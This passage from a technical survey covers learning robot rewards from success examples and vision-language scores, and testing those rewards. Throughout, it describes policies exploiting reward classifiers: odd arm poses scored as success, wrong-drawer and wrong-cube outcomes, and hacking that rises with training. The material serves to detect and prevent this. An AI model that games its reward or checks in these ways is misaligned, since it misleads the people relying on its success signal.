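p(e = 1 | s) = p_U(s | e = 1) · p_U(e = 1) / p_U(s),

where U stands for the user who supplied the examples. The examples reveal only the first factor, how often each state appears among the successes. To learn which of two strategies works more reliably, we would also need to know how often the user tried each one.

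If we ignore actions, VICE's best classifier has odds of p_U(s | e = 1)/q(s), where q(s) is how often the policy visits the state. These odds are proportional to the true probability of success only if the user visits each state as often as the policy does. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that this assumption is implicit in VICE and several other methods.

Suppose the engineer takes 80 photographs with the mug in the middle of the coaster and 20 with it near the edge, and both placements count as success. If the policy produces them equally often, the log-odds are higher for the middle by log 4 = 1.39. The policy then shifts towards the middle until its placements follow the same 80 to 20 split. VICE therefore matches the distribution of the examples rather than maximising the chance of success. This would matter if the more common placement were harder for the robot. Eysenbach and colleagues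 give the example of a person who tidies objects onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot can more easily reach the shelf near the floor.

The match is never exact, because the policy starts each attempt away from the goal. Suppose it reaches the coaster after 20 of 100 steps and keeps the mug there. The mug is then on the coaster in 80% of the policy's states and in all the examples, so D is 0.56 and the log-odds are 0.22. When the policy was spending only 1% of its time there, the log-odds were 4.6. The reward for a finished task has fallen by more than 4, although the task hasn't changed. The finished state still scores higher than the states leading up to it, so the signal doesn't vanish completely as it does in GAIL.

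### Comparing ANY with ALL

The first experiment tested the queries without any reward learning. Fu, Singh and colleagues manually set the event probability to exp(−distance to the goal) and trained policies with TRPO, the optimiser used in the original AIRL experiments. In one task, HalfCheetah had to move to a target position. In the other, called Lobber, a robot arm had to throw a block to a goal.

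| Lobber | Average distance to goal | Smallest distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The ANY policy tended to throw the block through the goal, while the ALL policy made a short toss that left the block near the goal but reached it less often. The pattern was the same on HalfCheetah, where the average distances were similar but the ANY policy came closer to the goal at its nearest point.

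Neither query describes the mug task well. ANY is satisfied even if the mug slides across the coaster and off the table, and ALL penalises the time the mug takes to reach the coaster. An AT query for the last step is closest to what the engineer means, but these experiments compared only ANY and ALL.

### Comparing the learned reward with a true success signal

The second experiment tested learning the event probability from examples, with five trials per setting. The Maze task was to move a point to a goal using overhead images, with 1,000 success states as examples. The Ant task was to crawl to a spot three metres away using joint angles and coordinates, with 500 examples. The Pusher task was to push an object to a goal using camera images and joint readings, with 10,000 examples.

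One alternative was a fixed classifier, trained in advance to separate the success states from those of a random policy. The other was the true signal, a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. On Pusher, the mean final distances to the goal under ALL were:

| Reward | Final distance |
|---|---|
| VICE | 0.09 |
| True success signal | 0.17 |
| Fixed classifier | 0.25 |

The fixed classifier also failed on Ant, but it did reasonably well on Maze, where VICE finished somewhat closer to the goal. According to Fu, Singh and colleagues, the policy trained on the fixed classifier raised the predicted log-probability to its limit without moving the object to the target. Since both classifiers had the same positive examples, the most obvious explanation for the difference is that VICE kept adding new negative ones.

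VICE also outperformed the true signal on Ant, though not on the easier Maze task. The policy did learn to push the object from the true signal, but it needed many more samples.

### How a learned reward can beat the true one

The true signal is 0 for both a near miss and a push in the wrong direction, so the policy can't learn from the difference between them. Fu, Singh and colleagues argue that the learned probability shapes the reward by rising as the object approaches the goal.

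Using the logarithm of the event's probability as the reward gives the policy a useful signal even when that probability is small. Suppose the estimated probability is 0.9 when the object is at the goal and falls by a factor of e for every 5 centimetres of distance. Moving the object from 40 to 35 centimetres away raises the probability by only 0.0005, while moving it the last 5 centimetres raises it by 0.57. Both moves raise the logarithm by 1, so a policy trained on log-probabilities gets the same increase in reward for each.

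A perfect classifier wouldn't provide this slope. If every success example shows the object at the goal, the ideal odds are zero everywhere else, whether the object is 5 centimetres away or 40. The slope arises because the network can't separate the two classes sharply, or because the classes overlap. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) warns that a VICE reward becomes sparse if the classifier distinguishes goal states from the policy's states too accurately, which is easy early in training. To make the boundary less sharp, it uses spectral normalisation, random crops and shifts of the images, and mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples.

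VICE may also help exploration. The odds have q(s) in the denominator, so if two wrong positions are equally unlike the examples but the policy has visited one ten times as often, the more visited one can score 2.3 lower. This pushes the policy towards positions it has tried less. *MURAL* (2021) also trains on success examples and the policy's own states, but uses a classifier designed to be less certain about unfamiliar states.

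The policy trained with VICE and the one trained on the true signal also received different information. The true signal requires a correct label for every state the policy visits. VICE needs no such labels, but on Pusher it started with 10,000 images of the goal, which the other policy never received. The result therefore supports VICE as a practical way to supervise a robot, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shape of the reward.

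Unlike potential-based shaping, this shaping isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. VICE uses the log-probability as the reward at every step, rather than the change in it, so the best policy can differ from the one that succeeds most often. Plan A, which hovers at the edge of the coaster under ALL, is an example. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021) derives a dense reward from the problem of inferring which actions lead to a desired outcome.

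When a reliable success signal is available, it can be combined with a learned one. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, use the reward

r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip( log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) ),

where r_out is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, λ sets the weight of the learned term, and clip limits its size. As in DrS, the discriminator learns to tell successful episodes from failed ones. VICE's classifier estimates whether a state is itself a success, so a gripper closing in on a distant mug may score badly. In the later method it can score well, because successful episodes contain it.

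Tsao and colleagues prove that when the dynamics are deterministic and visit counts replace the neural network, every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of success. With deterministic dynamics, any step that once led to success can do so again. A policy that leaves a successful path gets the lowest possible learned reward for each remaining step, so it could always do better by following the path to the end.

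The experiments used the method to improve policies that could already do part of each task. It reached success rates above 80% on 16 simulated kitchen tasks and on three tasks with a real robot arm. On two of the real tasks, training on the success signal alone produced no improvement.

Two further tests by Tsao and colleagues give only indirect evidence about VICE's discriminator, because both used the later method's. In the first, they replaced the log-odds with other increasing functions of D. The log-odds generally worked best, but every version clearly beat the sparse reward alone, so much of the benefit came from having a score at every step. In the second, they moved some successful episodes into the negative class, and learning slowed as their share increased. VICE does something similar once its policy starts to succeed, because it labels all the policy's states as negatives.

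### The cost of the examples and the training

The 10,000 success states for Pusher are easy to generate in a simulator. If an engineer needed 30 seconds to place a real mug and take each photograph, collecting 10,000 examples would take 83 hours. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that the original VICE method generally needs many examples because it receives no further information about the task, so the initial examples have to cover every appearance of success that matters.

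Like AIRL, the original method needs fresh data from the current policy for each update. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, this takes millions of samples, which may be impractical on a real robot. At ten samples a second, a million samples take about 28 hours of continuous motion.

VICE's original discriminator takes a state and an action, but a photograph of a mug on a coaster has no action attached. The engineer could record "no movement" as the action for every goal example, since the task is finished. But the discriminator could then recognise these examples by their lack of movement, and the policy would earn reward for standing still anywhere. Later versions avoid this by making the learned score depend only on the state.

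Eysenbach and colleagues tested VICE with fewer examples, 200 per task, on seven simulated manipulation tasks. Their own method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), skips the reward and trains a classifier to predict whether the policy will succeed in the future. If C is its output, the odds satisfy

C/(1 − C) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) + γ E[ C′/(1 − C′) ],

where C′ is the output at the next step. This is an AT query with the step drawn at random, and later steps are less likely. The success examples supply the first term, and the classifier's own predictions supply the second.

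RCE outperformed VICE and the other alternatives on all seven tasks. On some, including picking an object from a bin and hammering a nail, none of the alternatives made progress. Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed that each alternative could solve a simple reaching task, so the failures weren't due to completely broken implementations. But the comparison used 200 examples, fewer than the original VICE experiments used on any task, and RCE also struggled with harder tasks from images.

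Robotics software has kept parts of VICE. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, uses log p(e | s) as its reward and includes VICE as an option for users who don't want to collect negative examples by hand. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) contrasts VICE with HIL-SERL, which trains a success classifier and adds examples to correct the classifier's mistakes.

Other systems use a success classifier without the shaping. *PAKT* (2026), which teaches robots assembly tasks such as inserting a memory module, gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Outputs of 0.01 and 0.84 both give a reward of 0, so the policy needs another source of guidance towards the goal.

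## Keeping the policy from fooling the goal classifier

In classifier exploitation, a policy earns reward by reaching states that the goal classifier wrongly scores as success. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) includes a video of a robot arm that has to push a green object onto a red marker, with the output of a fixed classifier as its reward. The arm moves into an odd pose, and the classifier gives a success probability of 1.0 even though the object is not on the marker. The classifier's training data included no failures with the arm in that pose, so training had not lowered the classifier's score for it.

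### Why optimisation finds the errors

Even a very accurate classifier can fail this way. Suppose an untrained policy finishes the task in 0.1% of its episodes and ends in a state that fools the classifier in 1%. The classifier gives both outcomes a score of 1 and everything else 0, so it classifies 99% of episodes correctly. We then train the policy on this score, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the untrained policy. As with language models, the best policy multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's score, and rescales. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000 for a score of 1. The trained policy then succeeds in 9% of its episodes and fools the unchanged classifier in 91%.

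The opposite error does less damage. If the classifier gives a low score to a real success, the policy avoids that way of finishing the task and may find another.

A fixed classifier is safe only if its negative examples cover everything the policy might reach, and no one can collect images of every way a robot arm can fail. Small changes in the input can also sharply change a neural network's output, so the classifier may make errors on images close to its training images as well as on those far from them.

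### Adding the policy's own states

VICE corrects these errors as the policy encounters them. Suppose the policy spends 30% of its time in the odd pose, which appears in none of the success examples. When the classifier trains again, the pose occurs only among the negatives, so its ideal score is 0/(0 + 0.3) = 0, and training no longer favors staying there. The network usually lowers the score of similar poses too, so one correction can fix several errors. In Singh's video of VICE on the pushing task, the classifier's output closely follows actual success, and the robot learns to push the object to the marker.

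But the policy has to fall for each error before the classifier can unlearn it, and on a real robot that takes time.

### When a true success becomes a negative example

VICE labels all the policy's states as negatives, including the successful ones. Suppose an engineer photographs a book in each of ten slots on a shelf, equally often, and any slot counts as success. The policy learns to use one slot and spends half its time with the book there. That slot makes up 0.1 of the positives and 0.5 of the negatives, so the ideal classifier gives it

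0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17.

The classifier now scores a finished task as a probable failure. When the policy spent only 1% of its time in that slot, the score was 0.1/0.11 = 0.91. If the policy divided the same half of its time evenly among all ten slots, each would score 0.1/0.15 = 0.67. The reward therefore pushes the policy to use other slots, even though the task doesn't require variety.

This can also make the policy more likely to exploit the remaining errors. Suppose the network wrongly gives some unvisited pose a score of 0.6. Going there instead of achieving a real success would lower the policy's reward if the success scores 0.91, but raise it if the success scores 0.17.

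*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* tested the effect of labelling successful episodes as negatives in BabyAI, a simulated environment for following instructions. These labels significantly hindered learning. The experiments used full demonstrations rather than goal images, but the labelling problem is the same.

### Few examples and misleading photographs

A classifier trained on only a few goal images can memorise them and then give a low score to a new success that looks slightly different. Żołna and colleagues' discriminator similarly rejected expert demonstrations it had not trained on. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* states that VICE usually needs around 50,000 goal images when the input is a camera image.

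The photographs may also contain shortcuts, which are features that accompany success but aren't part of the task. Suppose the engineer places the mug by hand and parks the arm at the side for every photograph. The classifier can then identify success by the parked arm. The policy controls the arm, so it can collect reward by parking it without moving the mug. VICE's negatives help because once the policy parks the arm, parked arms appear in both classes and no longer distinguish them.

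Adding the policy's images as negatives doesn't help with a difference that the policy cannot influence. Suppose a jacket was hanging in the background when the engineer took the goal photographs, and someone has since removed it. Every new image from the policy lacks the jacket, so more negatives only strengthen the classifier's reliance on it. The classifier can then score everything the policy does near zero, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Bumping a fixed camera after taking the photographs would have the same effect. A camera on the robot's wrist is different, because the policy can change its angle and may learn to imitate the angle in the photographs.

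One precaution is to take the goal images shortly before training, using the same camera and varying the arm's position. *Self-Improving Robots* uses the last frames of demonstrations as its goal images, so the arm is where it would be after doing the task. In *MURAL*, the classifier for a simulated robot hand receives only the object's position, so it cannot reward a hand pose. This approach requires a way to track the object.

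*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which a robot had to drape a cloth over a box. The reward depended only on bringing the gripper to its final position, and the policy received only the gripper's position as input. The gripper went straight to the right place, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box.

### VICE-RAQ

The same researchers developed VICE-RAQ to reduce both the number of goal images and the time on the robot. RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries, in which the robot occasionally shows a person an image and asks whether it is a success. The algorithm repeats these steps:

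1. Run the current policy and store its states and actions in a replay buffer, which also holds data from earlier policies.
2. Train AIRL's discriminator with the goal images as positives and random states from the buffer as negatives.
3. Improve the policy on batches from the buffer, using the learned function f(s) as the reward.
4. At fixed intervals, ask the person about the state with the highest f since the last query. If it is a success, add it to the positives.

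Step 3 uses SAC, which can learn from old data. In principle, the old negatives in step 2 need weights to correct for the difference between past and current policies. VICE-RAQ omits these weights, and the paper cites Kostrikov and colleagues as evidence that this works in practice.

The buffer keeps old errors among the negatives, so the classifier is less likely to start scoring them highly again. It also slows the fall in score for real successes. If the policy has spent half its time in one bookshelf slot, but only during the latest tenth of the buffer, that slot makes up 5% of the negatives and its ideal score is 0.67 instead of 0.17. The score still falls as the buffer fills with successes.

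**Sampled actions.** A goal image comes without an action, so VICE-RAQ samples one from the current policy. The actions paired with goal images then look roughly like those in the policy's own data, so the classifier can't use actions to tell the two apart. The paper argues that training reaches the same solution as it would with real actions.

Sampling has a side effect when f depends only on the state. Let p₊(s) and q(s) be the shares of positives and negatives in state s. If the policy picks among c equally likely actions there, setting the derivative of the discriminator's objective to zero gives

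f(s) = log( p₊(s)/q(s) ) − log c.

f is 1.1 higher in a state where the policy always takes one action than in an otherwise identical state where it chooses among three equally likely actions. *Self-Improving Robots* avoids this difference by training an ordinary classifier on states, without using π(a|s).

**Mixup.** Mixup smooths the boundary between success and failure by training on blends of two inputs and their labels:

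s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

A blend of 70% of a success image and 30% of a failure image gets the label 0.7. The experiments drew the mixing weight λ uniformly between 0 and 1. In simulation, mixup greatly helped a robot arm open a door and pick up a ball, but slightly hurt its performance at pushing a mug. One possible reason is that a blend of two photographs shows two faint mugs rather than one mug halfway between them, so the classifier's score may change smoothly between blends but still jump as a real mug moves.

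The usual way to choose queries is to ask about the inputs the classifier is least sure of. The researchers found that this did not work very well, because they needed to eliminate false positives rather than classify every state accurately. Asking about the highest-scoring states is a more direct way to find false positives.

When queries are used without VICE, a "no" from the person adds a negative example that the classifier lacked. In VICE-RAQ, the queried state is already in the buffer as a negative, so only a "yes" adds information. The queries therefore mostly offset VICE's labeling of real successes as negatives, by adding those successes to the positives. The added positives also show the robot's arm, background and camera angle as they are during training, so the classifier can rely less on those details to tell positives from negatives. A single "yes" can have a large effect. With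 80 goal images and 6,000 states in the buffer, a newly confirmed image makes up 1/81 of the positives and 1/6,000 of the negatives, so its ideal score is about 0.99.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot

The simulated tests compared the methods on the same three tasks, with ten goal images and five training runs per task. On mug pushing, VICE with a replay buffer and VICE-RAQ both succeeded in every run. On door opening, VICE-RAQ reached nearly 100% success, while VICE alone and queries alone each succeeded in only some runs. Training with the fixed classifier or a true success signal failed in almost every run. VICE-RAQ also did best at picking up the ball.

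On a real Sawyer arm, the policy received only an 84 × 84 pixel colour image. The tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The researchers supplied 80 goal images for each task and tested each trained policy in ten trials.

| Task | Training time | Queries | VICE-RAQ | Queries alone | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
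| Mug | about 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth | about 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book | about 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The person labelled fewer than 0.5% of the states the robot visited. VICE-RAQ succeeded in all 30 trials and the fixed classifier in none, which is strong evidence that the combination helps. The differences between VICE alone and queries alone are harder to interpret. Each result appears to come from one trained policy, and in simulation both methods varied a lot between training runs. A policy that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could also have a true success rate of about 70%.

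The robot usually put the book in the slot nearest to where the arm started. With a single goal image, it would have used the same slot every time. Because the arm's starting position varied, choosing the nearest slot also meant using different slots, so this test may have put little pressure on the policy to leave a slot that already worked.

The researchers regard 50 queries per training run as a nontrivial burden, and suggest that better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty could reduce it.

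### Scoring unfamiliar states

*MURAL* builds uncertainty into the score. To score a state s, it adds s to the training data as a success and fits one classifier, then adds it as a failure and fits another. If p₁ is the first classifier's probability of success at s and p₀ the second's probability of failure, the reward is

r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

When the data strongly support one label, the classifier fits the other poorly. Far from the data, it can fit either label, so the reward is close to ½.

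The formula is easy to work out when each state has its own separate estimate. Suppose a state appears G times among the success examples and N times among the policy's states. Adding one success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding one failure gives p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). So

r(s) = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

An odd pose that appears nowhere in the data scores ½ rather than the 1.0 in Singh's video. Its score falls to 1/10 after eight visits and 1/100 after 98. Because ½ is still higher than the score of a familiar failure, the reward encourages the policy to visit unfamiliar states. This is intended, since *MURAL* is mainly a method for exploration.

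Fitting two networks for every state would be far too slow. *MURAL* uses meta-learning, which trains a network so that a single gradient step approximates each of these fits. In simulated mazes, arm tasks, walking and hand manipulation, it learned faster than VICE and often reached better final performance. In one test, the VICE policy got stuck in a place that was close to the goal in a straight line but didn't lead to it. Weight decay and early stopping, common ways to smooth a classifier, can create similar traps. Most of the tests used exact positions instead of images, so they are weak evidence about shortcuts in photographs.

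### Treating the policy's data as unlabelled

Positive-unlabelled learning avoids labelling the policy's successes as failures by treating the policy's data as a mixture, in which a fraction ρ are successes and the rest are failures. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) applies this to adversarial imitation as a remedy for discriminators that are too accurate.

The method estimates the loss on failures by taking the loss on all the policy's data and subtracting ρ times the loss that the success examples would have as negatives. A floor at zero stops the estimate from becoming negative when the classifier overfits. If the mixture assumption holds, the ideal score is

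D(s) = ρ p₊(s) / q(s).

In the bookshelf example, ρ is 0.5. If the policy divides its successes evenly among the ten slots, each slot scores 0.5 × 0.1/0.05 = 1, as it should. But the formula assumes that the policy's successes are distributed like the engineer's examples. If all the successes use one slot, that slot scores 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.1, which is lower than under VICE. The share ρ also changes as the policy improves, and finding its value requires labels.

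This was one of the methods that Eysenbach and colleagues compared with recursive classification of examples (RCE), and RCE did better on every task.

### Classifying future success

In RCE, the policy chooses actions that raise C, the classifier's prediction of future success. The success examples get the label 1. A transition from the policy's data gets the label

γw / (1 + γw), where w = C′/(1 − C′)

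and C′ is the prediction at the next step. If the classifier gives the next state even odds of success, then w = 1, and at γ = 0.99 the current state gets a label of 0.497 instead of 0.

This fixes the scores of states that lead to a success, but not the score of the success itself. In the bookshelf example, weighing the examples against the policy's data gives ideal odds of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a book that stays in the policy's usual slot, which is again a score of 0.17. But a state 20 steps earlier now has odds of 0.99²⁰ × 0.2 = 0.16, while VICE's ideal classifier would give it zero.

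| Method | All successes in one slot | Successes divided among ten slots |
|---|---|---|
| VICE | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| *MURAL*, with 100 examples and 100 policy states | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Positive-unlabelled learning, with the correct ρ | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| RCE | 0.17 | 0.67 |

(These are ideal scores for a slot that the policy uses, in the example above. They are not measurements.)

Eysenbach and colleagues also analyse a version designed for the worst-case assumption about how often the user visited each state. The best policy then tries to reach many of the success examples, not only the easiest ones. This behaviour, which looked like a defect in VICE, is useful here because the policy still succeeds if some of the examples later turn out to be wrong.

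RCE learned some tasks from images. In one, a simulated arm had to reach an object whose size changed in every episode, so it could never reproduce a success example exactly. Only RCE made any progress on another task, clearing an object off a table. But Eysenbach and colleagues report that its predictions are poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of success. Removing the separate reward also doesn't stop the policy from pursuing predictions that are too high.

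### Learning without manual resets

Most of these experiments reset the starting position before each attempt, which on a real robot may require a person to put the mug back each time. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without resets in a task where a simulated three-fingered hand had to move an object into a given position. VICE with SAC made no progress when learning from images without resets.

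Learning from exact object positions was easier. With resets, it took about 200,000 samples with the true reward and 700,000 with VICE. Without resets, it took 500,000 and 1 million, respectively. But policies trained without resets performed very badly from new starting positions, because the object had spent almost all of training near the goal. Having the object near the goal so often also fills VICE's negatives with successes, as in the bookshelf example.

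Zhu and colleagues added a second policy that takes over at regular intervals and moves the object into unfamiliar positions. They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers, to make learning from images more like learning from exact positions. With both additions, a real three-fingered hand learned several tasks from images without human intervention.

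*Self-Improving Robots* uses a second policy, guided by demonstrations, to undo the task. The classifier has an easier task than the policy and trains more slowly. A real arm practised for 10 to 30 hours per task, with a person resetting it about once an hour. The table compares the result with behaviour cloning over 50 trials.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
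| Grasping a cube, new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a peg | 4% | 52% |

These gains come from the whole system, which also trains on 50 demonstrations of doing each task and 50 of undoing it. In simulation, replacing the VICE reward with the true one improved results slightly. Imitating the demonstrations mattered more with the learned reward, perhaps because it was noisier.

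### What robot-learning software uses

*SERL* offers VICE as a protection against states that fool the classifier, but its published experiments didn't use VICE. The robot learned to insert a circuit-board component in 20 minutes with a hand-written reward, and to route a cable in 31 minutes with a binary classifier trained on labelled successes and failures. Learning to move an object between two bins took 105 minutes, also with classifiers, and required one policy for each direction. The robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task.

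A binary classifier can therefore be enough. *SERL* starts from 20 demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from them, which keeps the policy close to sensible behaviour. The cable task also started within a region 20 centimetres square. The demonstrations and the small starting region probably gave the policy fewer chances to find an odd pose that fools the classifier, though the experiments didn't test this.

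Its successor, HIL-SERL, corrects the classifier's mistakes more like RAQ than VICE, because a person decides which states count as failures. Thresholding the classifier's output, as in PAKT, removes the slope that could lead a policy towards a false positive, but a policy that reaches one by luck still gets the full reward.

### Vision-language models as rewards

Newer systems use a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, to score a robot's video against a written instruction. The engineer needs no goal images, and the same model can score many tasks, but the scores can still be wrong. *RoboReward* (2026) examines Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. It also gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above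 the towel it was meant to be on. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies how rewording the instruction changes the score of the same video.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (*From Demonstrations to Rewards*, 2026) trained a policy on the yes-or-no output of a vision-language model that had not been adapted to the task. In a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, the model often predicted success too early. Across five training runs, the predicted reward kept rising, but the policy never completed the task.

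Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training. It cuts 3 to 10 labelled demonstrations into clips of every length, so most clips end before the task is done. A second model proposes new instructions, and the search keeps those that improve

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted).

With the small weight, accepting one more failure in a hundred lowers the score as much as rejecting every success. An instruction that always produces "no" scores 1.00 out of 1.01, so Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search from different starting points to avoid settling on it. In simulation, they report better policies than other vision-language rewards produced, and a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot. But nearly all the failures in the search are unfinished parts of good demonstrations, and they don't include an arm in a strange pose or a robot that moves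 the wrong object.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a robot moved the wrong object, which in their task meant failing to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but opening the upper drawer further. They fine-tuned the same initial policy on two vision-language rewards, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and on the simulator's measure of task completion. They then tested some of the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward.

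| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong drawer, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose as much as successes did, so the success rate alone would make it look as if Robometer was working. The usual accuracy check is misleading too. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer failures were only about a sixth of all failures, so the easier cases dominated the average.

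The exponential formula from the start of this section explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both become more common. Robometer gives both outcomes high scores and most other failures low ones. If training doubles the weight of both outcomes, success rises from 17% to 26% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 21%. A false positive becomes more common if it outscores the behaviour it replaces, even when success scores higher still.

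Luo, Xu and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements would cause problems in a second task, stacking a cube with a decoy nearby. Training raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had predicted, but not in the other two.

The bottom row of the table shows their fix. Before scoring an attempt, they redraw its video so that every object the instruction doesn't name stays in its original position. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because that drawer never moves in the redrawn video. This requires no labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene. Redrawing is straightforward in a simulator, which is where they trained these policies before testing them on the real arm.

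## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

Each of the following checks starts by freezing the reward, so that every result applies to the same function. The checks also need a measure of success that is independent of the reward, such as the judgment of a person who watches videos of the robot without seeing the reward scores.

### Train a new policy from scratch

As the MountainCar result showed, a good policy trained alongside a reward proves little about the reward. The first check is therefore to train a new policy from random weights, using only the frozen reward.

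Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, did this in the maze from the original AIRL experiments. They also tested two simpler ways to learn a reward, from direct labels of the true reward and from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The table gives mean true returns, with those for the new policies taken over nine runs.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
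|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Direct labels | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's own policies did as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's learned reward failed even in the same maze. Fu and colleagues had reported almost perfect transfer for state-only AIRL in a similar test, so a method's published success doesn't replace testing the particular reward we plan to use.

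More training can make the problem worse. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for HalfCheetah from 2,000 comparisons between short clips. They varied how long the policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. With more steps, the original policy got better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward got worse. This is probably because nearly all the clips from the longest runs showed good running, so the reward gave little guidance to a new policy, which starts out running badly. The effect didn't appear in a small gridworld.

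Testing a learned reward takes more than one new policy, because results can vary widely between policies. In a second gridworld, McKinney and colleagues found that some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse. The reward network had given high scores to places that the original policy rarely visited, and only some of the new policies learned to go there. Averaging five reward networks lowered those scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. The original policy's performance hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the improvement.

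When a new policy fails, either the reward or the optimiser could be at fault. Scoring some successful attempts with the frozen reward helps show which. If the failed policy gets a higher learned return than the successes, the reward is wrong. If it gets a lower one, the optimiser has failed to find behaviour with a higher learned return. It also helps to train a second policy, as a control, with the same algorithm on a reward we trust. If that policy fails too, the test gives little evidence about the learned reward.

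Passing a test shows only that a learned reward works in the environment where it was tested. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. A policy that optimizes this reward correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

### Plot the learned reward against success

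The second check is to save the policy at regular intervals during this training and plot each saved policy's learned reward and independently judged success on the same graph. If both rise, the reward is still a useful guide. If both stay flat, the policy isn't learning. If the learned reward keeps rising while success falls, the policy is exploiting an error in the reward, and more training will usually reduce success further.

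A calculation shows how a reward can look good at first and then fail. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds in 10% of attempts, and each success gets a reward of 0.8. In another 0.1% of attempts, the policy reaches an odd pose that wrongly gets 1.0. All other attempts get 0. As in the previous section, we multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(r/β) and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Lowering β lets the policy move further from where it started, much as longer training does.

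| β | Average learned reward | Success | Odd pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.08 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.025 | 0.99 | 3% | 97% |

An engineer who stopped at the second row would probably approve the reward, so it makes sense to run the test for longer than the real training will last. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. The corrected rewards mostly worked for new policies, but in a simulation of glucose monitoring, the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the reward learning had used. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the reward learning, so in effect the reward comes with a limit on training steps.

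The intervals between saved policies also matter. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found that hacking developed gradually in 67% of cases, appeared within 10 to 20 episodes in 24%, and came and went in 9%. A single test at the end of training could miss hacking that comes and goes.

This plot only works with a fixed reward. While a discriminator is training, its scores at different times come from different functions, and AIRL's log-odds move towards zero as the policy improves. To study the original training run, we can score all its recorded episodes with the final reward. Plotting each kind of failure separately also helps, since success and wrong-object failures can rise together, as they did in the drawer experiment.

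### Compare the reward with a reference

Sometimes a reference reward exists, for example in a simulator that reports the mug's exact position. We can then compare the two rewards without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes both differences first:

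1. Choose a collection of transitions (s, a, s′) on which to compare the rewards, called the coverage distribution.
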